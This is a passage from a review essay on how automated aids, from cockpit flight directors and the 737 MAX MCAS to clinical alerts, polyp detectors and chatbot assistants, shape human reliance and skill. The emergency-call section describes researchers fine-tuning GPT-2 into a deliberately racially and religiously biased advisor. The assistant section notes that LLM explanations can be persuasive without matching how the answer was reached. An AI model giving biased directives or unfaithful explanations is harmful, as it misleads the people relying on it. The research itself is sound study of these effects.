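According to this reconstruction, the bars showed a nose-up command during the stall warning and could have led the pilot to hold a pitch of about 12.5 degrees. The aircraft's actual pitch stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it.

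The claim that he was following the bar is an inference. The BEA says in its analysis that he "likely attempted to track" it, but says in its recommendations that it is not certain that the crew followed the bars, or even noticed them disappearing and returning. The match could have other explanations. A pitch of 12.5 degrees also appears in the procedure for a stall warning during take-off, which he may have remembered. He may also have raised the nose because he believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said that he had that impression and reduced power.

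The timing also limits how much the bars can explain. They did not direct the pilot to climb thousands of feet, because when he began the climb they were either absent or showing guidance toward the cruising altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, they at first indicated a lower nose, and his movements were consistent with that. The case against them is stronger from 2:10:47, when they contradicted the stall warning. Their return may have made them more credible, because a pilot could reasonably assume that the computers would display only valid orders.

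The BEA recommended a review of whether pilots should have to switch the flight director bars back on themselves. It also wanted the bars to disappear or show appropriate commands when a stall warning sounds. Hiding the bars would remove the command but leave the pilot with the evidence. The pilot would lose no useful guidance in this case, because a command to climb is wrong whenever the wings have stalled.

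### The 737 MAX's undisclosed control function

Boeing left the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals, and pilots did not know it existed. MCAS automatically moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board.

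Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, reported in 2019 that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening. The aircraft should also have warned them that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled that alert correctly.

Disclosure alone did not solve the problem. Boeing had already told airlines about MCAS when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar fault, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the motor that MCAS used but then could not move the tailplane by hand. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and push the nose down only once per activation.

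### Whether automation erodes flying skill

The co-pilots of Flight 447 had had little chance to acquire the skill they needed, although the accident is often cited as a case of deskilling. Neither had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they knew the warning was coming. Long-haul work also gave them little routine practice. The pilot flying had made 16 landings in the previous six months, and his colleague had made nine.

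In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

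Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that attention to the evidence matters as well as its display, because a pilot who is thinking about something else gets no practice from a visible altimeter. But the study was small and measured each pilot's skill only once, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost or whether mind-wandering caused the loss.

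Hand-flying skill can also decline. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand from the basic instruments, without flight director bars. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Measuring small deviations from the ideal path across many pilots can reveal a decline that the graders of the 16 pilots in the 747 study would consider acceptable, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict.

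Both studies point to lack of practice, more than hidden evidence, as the reason pilots lose skill. Short-haul and long-haul pilots see much the same instruments and differ mainly in how often they use them to fly by hand. The map display is a partial exception. It shows the aircraft's position directly, so pilots no longer have to work it out from separate navigation readings, one of the tasks they had trouble with. The flight director may have a similar effect, since a pilot can keep the bars centred without interpreting the readings around them. Leaving the evidence on the screen is therefore not enough to preserve pilots' skill in using it. Airlines also need to schedule flying with the flight director and autopilot switched off.

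### Recommendations and continuous support for diversions

An aid can also be designed to keep pilots engaged before anything goes wrong. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this on *diversions*, which are decisions to land somewhere other than the planned destination. Pilots usually have minutes to make such a decision, and often no option is clearly right.

Thirty-two professional pilots, eight in each of four groups, used an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. In every group the tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with their runways, weather, distance and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The groups differed in what the software added:

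- The baseline group saw only this information, and only after an emergency began.
- The recommendation group also received up to three recommended airports once an emergency began, with coloured highlights marking possible problems.
- The continuous-support group saw the table and highlights during normal flight as well as in the emergency, but received no recommendations.
- The combined group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

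Every group therefore saw evidence. The highlights added small verdicts, such as that a runway was too wet, and the recommendations added a directive.

Each pilot faced three emergencies. In the first two, an engine failure and a passenger's heart attack, the software's top recommendation was reasonable. Almost every pilot chose that option, including those who saw no recommendation, so showing the recommendation made little difference.

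The third emergency was designed to test whether pilots relied too much on the software. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the other aircraft that would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers counted pilots as relying too much on the software if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

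| Version | Chose Hanover | Risk relative to baseline (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92–39.18) | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56–28.40) | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39–23.07) | 0.28 |

Recommendations probably misled pilots, although the estimate is very imprecise and its p-value would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for three comparisons. The experiment does not establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because a difference between six pilots and four could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.30 by the same test).

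Continuous support may have misled some pilots too. The software highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, one of the better choices. Baseline pilots saw the same runway reports and dismissed them as unimportant. Pilots who saw the highlights often agreed the runways were acceptable but found the red hard to ignore, and some looked for airports without it.

The researchers had expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance but slow decisions, yet pilots who had it decided no more slowly than those with recommendations. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than the baseline group, those with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. The 85-second difference was not significant at the 5% level. After the heart attack, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner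 than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.073). In the third emergency, where nobody was in a hurry, the groups took similar times.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the faster decisions partly to preparation. Several pilots with continuous support had already chosen an airport for an urgent landing before the passenger fell ill, and in the combined group the recommendation then confirmed their choice. Pilots who had only the recommendation first had to check it. Preparation helped less when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had planned for a quick landing nearby but now needed a convenient airport close to their destination.

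Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit of the tablet was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some suggested that the software should hold back its recommendation until the pilot had made a choice, just as a good captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own.

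Few pilots asked how the software reached its recommendations. Far more (17) wanted to know what its figures included, for instance whether the remaining fuel counted the final reserve. The researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations alone still chose Hanover. A "traffic not considered" note beside the recommendation might have worked better than a briefing before the flight.

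## Hospital and emergency-call AI that informs, flags or recommends

Hospital software can organise the evidence, flag a risk or recommend a treatment. Two experiments compared these forms, and their results on recommendations seem to conflict. In one, only the display that included a recommendation clearly helped trauma doctors. In the other, recommendations passed a model's racial and religious bias on to the people who read them.

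### Trauma decisions with and without a recommendation

When a badly injured child reaches an emergency department, the team's leaders have minutes to decide on treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery, while colleagues call out their findings. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two displays for this situation.

The first display listed the findings as they came in, highlighted abnormal ones and showed how the vital signs were changing. It drew on Miller's proposal that software should help people test their own ideas. It showed mostly evidence, though marking a blood pressure as abnormal is already a small judgment. The second display was the same until the end of the report, when it added a risk estimate and a recommendation about each of the two treatments.

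Thirty-four doctors and one nurse practitioner, from six US health systems, each worked through 12 cases based on real patients. For each case, they heard a recorded report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish answering. Each person worked without AI in three cases, with the information display in three, and with the display and recommendations in six.

The researchers chose difficult cases and simulated the AI so they could control its errors. Of the 12 recommendations assigned to each participant, nine were right and three were wrong. Participants knew the system could make mistakes but not how often. One participant had trouble playing the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions.

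| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) | 0.15 |

Participants were significantly more accurate than with no AI only when the display included recommendations. But they were not significantly more accurate with that display than with the one without recommendations, so the result does not establish that the recommendations made the difference. Participants were right about 56% of the time with no AI. With recommendations available, they were right in 64% of the answers they settled on during the report and 68% of those they settled on afterwards. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation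 in only 15 of 408 decisions, which accounts for less than 4 percentage points of the gain. Some of the rest may have come from the information that both displays shared, or from chance.

Neither display made participants slower.

### Right and wrong recommendations in the trauma cases

Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in about a third of the decisions. When it appeared, they were correct in 132 of 203 decisions (65%) if the recommendation was right, and in 36 of 71 (51%) if it was wrong. This gap probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the researchers gave wrong recommendations only for borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. Across all 408 decisions, including those made before the recommendation appeared, whether the recommendation was right had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.47).

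Wrong recommendations probably did little harm because they came late. In about half of all decisions, participants gave a first answer before they had heard the examination findings. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct first answer, they abandoned that answer in only 2 of 31 cases. When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong first answer, they corrected their answer in 15 of 66 cases.

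Their independence also made them less accurate. Participants who saw a recommendation made the correct decision 61% of the time, but would have been right 74% of the time if they had always followed it. By the override condition, if both kinds of error were equally bad, they would have done better to follow the AI once it was right more than about 60% of the time. But they had no way of knowing that the AI was that accurate, and in a real emergency a missed transfusion and an unnecessary one are not equally bad.

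Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but the software would have less information to base it on. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite studies in which people who had to decide before seeing advice accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong.

### Flags and instructions from a biased model

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested advice that people saw alongside the case. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white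 or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI. The other four received advice from a language model that was either biased or unbiased and gave either instructions or flags. An instruction was to call for either police or medical help. A flag marked the call for risk of violence and appeared only when the model detected that risk. In the terms used here, the instruction is a directive and the flag is a verdict.

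The biased model suggested involving the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers created it by retraining GPT-2, an early language model, on only about 2,000 short example sentences.

The table shows the odds of calling the police for an African-American man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion the summary did not mention. Only the figures in the "biased instructions" column differ significantly from 1.

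| Participants | Man in crisis | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people | African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Flags did not pass on the bias because people did not follow them. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a flag from the same model had no significant effect (0.87). A person who reads "risk of violence" still has to judge whether the risk is serious enough to call the police, which gives them a reason to go back to the summary. Having to make a similar judgment may have helped Sarter and Schroeder's pilots when a status display was wrong about icing.

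The evidence that wording matters is stronger for religion than for race. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals suggests that chance could explain the difference between instructions and flags for African-American men, but probably not for Muslim men. The two designs also differed in more than wording, since the instructions explicitly recommended medical help, while the flag design implied it only by showing no flag.

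Flags also had less influence than instructions when the model was unbiased. Its instructions raised the odds that a clinician would call the police by a factor of 2.74, and its flags raised them by a factor of 1.57. The experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show which wording led to better decisions overall. If a model is accurate and fair, the weaker influence of its flags is a disadvantage.

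Clinicians were about as susceptible to the biased instructions as lay people. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags, while lay people showed no significant response, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the groups differ.

Expertise may have offered little protection because the bias was almost impossible to see in a single case. A suggestion to call the police about one agitated man can look reasonable, and the unfairness appears only when many calls are compared. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) makes a similar point about software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used one such model before an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have measured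 these error rates, even with each patient's full record.

### A cardiac arrest alert without reasons

Emergency dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest from a caller's description so they can tell the caller to start chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in Copenhagen of software that analysed the conversation as it happened and displayed an alert if it identified a possible arrest. Over 169,049 calls, the software detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%.

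The researchers randomly showed or suppressed the alert for each suspected arrest. In the main analysis of 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert appeared some 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves.

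The alert could have improved recognition only slightly in this trial, because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine out of ten of those unaided. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, which was more than the alert could have achieved even if dispatchers had always followed it. A simple calculation from the results puts the alert's effect between about 2 points worse and 7 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw on other calls, which would have improved their performance in the control group.

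Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert on the screen. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the alert did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it or how confident the software was. Two of the trial's researchers co-wrote the paper. The dispatchers had the evidence, because they could hear the whole call, but they had no explanation linking the alert to something the caller had said, such as a description of strange breathing.

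The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because more than four in five were false. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised. Obeying would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary response, which is plausible given how quickly survival falls without compressions. But dispatchers would not see that calculation during a call, and they would mostly remember false alarms.

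In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) notes that no study has investigated why the dispatchers did not act on the alerts, and mentions poor communication and training as other possible reasons. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

A better interface might help. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) describes one from the Danish company Corti that adds important cues from the conversation to a call history beside the operator's notes. A trial could randomly show dispatchers the same alert with or without the phrases that triggered it. The result is hard to predict, since in research cited by Amann and colleagues, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes, possibly because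 they had too much to read.

### Polyp detection when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. The most important polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools draw a box around each suspected polyp on the live video, so the doctor sees the flag and the evidence together.

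In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. In colonoscopies without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6–10.5). After adjustment for factors including the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53–0.89). According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was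 part of the cause.

If the trial's 14.4-point gain and the Polish 6-point loss both applied in one clinic, the clinic would see a net gain by using AI in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies. The loss would still affect patients examined without AI.

The Polish study cannot establish that AI caused the fall because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A seasonal change, a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. After AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Doctors therefore could not save the AI for difficult patients, which reduces the concern about patient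 mix.

### A Norwegian study that found no loss of skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis.

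| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76–1.12), which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate.

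The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study may also have missed a decline in detecting only the smallest polyps. AI did not raise detection among the experienced doctors in that study, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

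Its result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also still learning, and an average of almost two years passed between their first colonoscopy in the study and those in the last phase. Normal improvement over that time could have hidden some harm from AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about another study, which lasted three years and found no decline in detection without AI.

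Evidence about the benefit to experienced doctors also conflicts. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The study measured performance with AI available, so it does not establish how doctors perform when the AI is off.

### Why a visible image may not protect skill

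The Polish doctors could see the full video in every colonoscopy, so if AI did cause the decline, hidden evidence was not the reason. But a doctor who expects a box to appear may search the image less actively. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. That would give them less practice at searching.

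Mammogram readers can also overlook visible signs of cancer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The study was small, its cases contained unusually many AI errors, and it measured reliance on AI during the task, not a lasting loss of skill.

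In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw each mammogram with a suggested category for how suspicious it was. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experienced readers were better at using the image to catch wrong suggestions, but even they accepted many errors that they would probably have avoided alone. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a much higher error rate than real systems have.

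### What intensive-care clinicians want to see

Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held group interviews with seven nurses and resident doctors working in intensive care in Bristol. The clinicians wanted any recommendation to come with supporting evidence. They preferred a simple display with layers of further detail behind it, and they did not want another separate system to consult. They cared more about trends than single readings.

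They gave reasons for caution about displays that label readings as normal or abnormal. One nurse pointed out that a standard blood pressure is wrong for some patients. Several said it was important to look at the patient from the end of the bed, which reveals things, such as delirium, that the recorded data may not capture. Software that shows all its evidence can therefore still omit what a nurse would notice on entering the room.

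The seven people all came from one hospital and none was a consultant, so their preferences cannot be generalized to the profession. Those preferences also do not prove that such a display would improve care.

In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, trauma clinicians disagreed about the AI's recommendations, which 18 participants considered and 12 ignored. An emergency doctor valued advice that made them stop and think, even if it might be wrong, while a surgeon found contrary advice "discomfiting". Some feared legal trouble if they rejected a recommendation and the patient did badly. Clinicians had fewer worries about the information display, which one surgical trainee called "pretty objective", although it too could mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or omitting a test that nobody had done yet.

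Before the experiment, the researchers asked 19 physicians what such a system should show them. Seventeen wanted the recommended treatment and 15 wanted the patient information behind it, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed. The model's performance would be among the most useful things for them to know, because the best threshold for rejecting a recommendation depends on it.

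## AI assistants that give answers, explanations or sources

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to answer questions on almost any subject. It often gives its verdict, its explanation and some apparent evidence in one fluent paragraph, so the three can be harder for users to tell apart than they would be on a defibrillator or cockpit display.

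Suppose someone asks an assistant whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The assistant could just answer "no". It could also explain that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 440 million, so the share is roughly 48%. Or it could provide evidence by linking to a page of population statistics. The assistant wrote the figures in its explanation, so although they look like evidence, they may be wrong if the answer is wrong. The user can check both against the source.

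An assistant's explanation usually gives reasons to believe that its answer is correct. The explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached that answer, as Sun warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

An AI's answer can change people's minds even when it comes without a reason. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21" without explanation, and participants could revise their estimates. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They moved furthest when it contradicted an estimate they had been almost sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The pattern was the same whether or not they knew how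 accurate the AI was. Evidence would also be most useful when the person and the AI sharply disagree, because one of them must be badly wrong.

### How explanations and sources change reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 people answered eight of 12 factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant that was right half the time. The assistant's replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

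The table shows how often participants rejected the assistant's answers. The last column is an estimate of how often participants would have been right if the assistant had been right 90% of the time.

| Reply | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Users' accuracy with a 90% accurate assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 72% |
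| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 69% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 74% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants rejected correct bare answers more often than incorrect ones. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative than looking at the absolute figures.

Participants accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when the assistant gave sources than when it gave only an answer. Adding an explanation to a bare answer made them accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanation still helps overall when the assistant is right more than about 30% of the time.

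People rejected more wrong answers when given sources without an explanation than with any other format, so this format may be better when errors do serious harm. With a 90% accurate assistant, leaving out the explanation would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. That figure is rough because it depends on differences of only a few percentage points.

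An explanation can also expose a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Most participants therefore missed or ignored contradictions they could have found without opening a source.

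### Fact-checking with the documents in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The screen showed each verdict and how certain the system was, and participants could click to reveal two documents the verdict was based on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

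Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, on the explanation in 51.8% and on their own knowledge in 20.3%.

They accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of incorrect ones. Under the override condition with equal losses, they would have done better to accept every verdict once the system was right more than about 71% of the time. But their alternative to accepting a verdict was to "do more research", which is usually a smaller loss than rejecting a correct verdict outright, so checking would remain worthwhile up to a higher accuracy.

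In the experiment, explanations did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts when documents were available. Participants accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. Warren and colleagues suggest that people could use the documents to spot flaws in an explanation. The experiment can't establish that the documents reduced reliance on wrong verdicts, because every group had them. Testing this would require a further group that saw the explanations without any documents.

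In a small pilot, participants focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit for each claim and asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. When an assistant shows good evidence, users may have little need for its answer, which is useful for accuracy but saves less time.

### Whether people read the evidence

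Evidence can help people catch an error only if they read it, and many don't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and participants opened one in only 26% of the cases where they could. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which click rates were only about 7%, even for health questions.

Effort and placement may explain the much higher figure in the fact-checking experiment. Its documents opened beside the claim, whereas the links in the other experiment led to outside websites where users had to find the relevant passage. But fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than trivia, and the fact-checkers knew their task was to judge the AI. A fair test would give people the same questions and sources, and randomly vary only whether the relevant passage appeared on screen or behind a link.

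There is firmer evidence that explanations discourage people from reading the documents. Warren and colleagues assigned explanations at random, and 83% of participants without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the documents less, but the correlation was small. Trusting users are the most likely to miss an error, so a design that relies on users becoming suspicious before they check the evidence will fail some of the people who most need to check it.

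Sources may help even when people don't open them. When the assistant in the trivia experiment was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time without sources, 24.2% when they had sources but opened none, and 37.0% when they opened at least one. Slightly more than half of the total benefit came from the quarter of cases in which participants opened a source. This split is approximate, because people who open sources may be more careful anyway.

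Participants who opened a source also spent about a minute longer on the question. Suppose that opening sources caused the whole difference in accuracy, and that the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers. Checking 100 answers would take about 100 extra minutes and correct less than one more of the assistant's errors. It would also lead users to accept six or seven right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. That benefit is small for the time spent on trivia questions, but it could be well worth the time for drug doses. Putting the relevant sentence next to the answer would reduce the time needed to check it.

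Researchers supplied relevant documents in both experiments, so neither measured the effect of bad sources. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT, and one became less confident after finding links that did not open or were irrelevant. Participants still agreed with a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

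Withholding the answer is a more drastic way to make people use the evidence. Miller calls this *hypothesis-driven* support and illustrates it by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. At a talk, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as supporting evidence. It lists the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask for the same analysis of melanoma.

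The argument for this design is that good decision-makers look for evidence against their first idea, and a tool that only justifies its own recommendation does not help them do so. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers reached an early conclusion and then tried to disprove it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

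This kind of support is still not neutral. The software reaches a conclusion each time it eliminates a diagnosis or counts a feature for or against a disease. A mistake in any of these conclusions could mislead a doctor, so the photograph of the lesion should stay visible.

Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and that the design probably won't reduce mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation, despite what Miller's audience said about Bluster. The approach is also at an early stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal method for weighing arguments for and against each hypothesis, but presents it as a long-term research agenda.

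### What happened when the recommendation was missing

Benk and Miller compared the two approaches using word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, which included some chosen to mislead them. The 290 participants, all in the UK, each had 10 practice puzzles with feedback and 10 test puzzles without it.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One had no AI. Another received only a recommendation, a third received a recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth received a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation. The researchers used prepared outputs from GPT-4, a language model, and set the accuracy of these outputs at 70%.

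The groups differed significantly in how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present, but not in overall accuracy. The table shows the difference between each group's evidence threshold and that of the group without AI, in the standard-deviation units of signal detection theory. A negative number means that the group needed less evidence.

| Support | Difference in threshold | p-value |
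|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

The strongest result is the effect of adding an explanation. There is weaker evidence that hypothesis-driven support preserves people's own threshold better than a bare recommendation does. Those two estimates differ by only 0.10, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance could explain the gap.

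Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because a test of accuracy alone would not reveal it. The bias isn't necessarily harmful. A hypothetical participant might recognise 50% of real themes and wrongly accept 10% of false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise those rates to about 63% and 17%. If real and false themes were equally common, the participant's accuracy would rise from 70% to 73%. The participants without AI were also cautious, so some of them may have benefited from a push towards saying yes. In a forensic investigation, where saying yes can mean accusing an innocent person, the same push could do serious harm.

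Participants with hypothesis-driven support also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. They were not significantly more accurate, although their ability to tell real themes from false ones improved the most between practice and test.

The paper concludes that experts are as susceptible to the hidden bias as novices, but its participants were lay people recruited online, and "expertise" meant how much they knew about this kind of puzzle. Those who knew more were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. This does not show how a forensic analyst would respond to a recommendation about a suspect, and the researchers say they still need to study experts.

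### Learning from facts instead of answers

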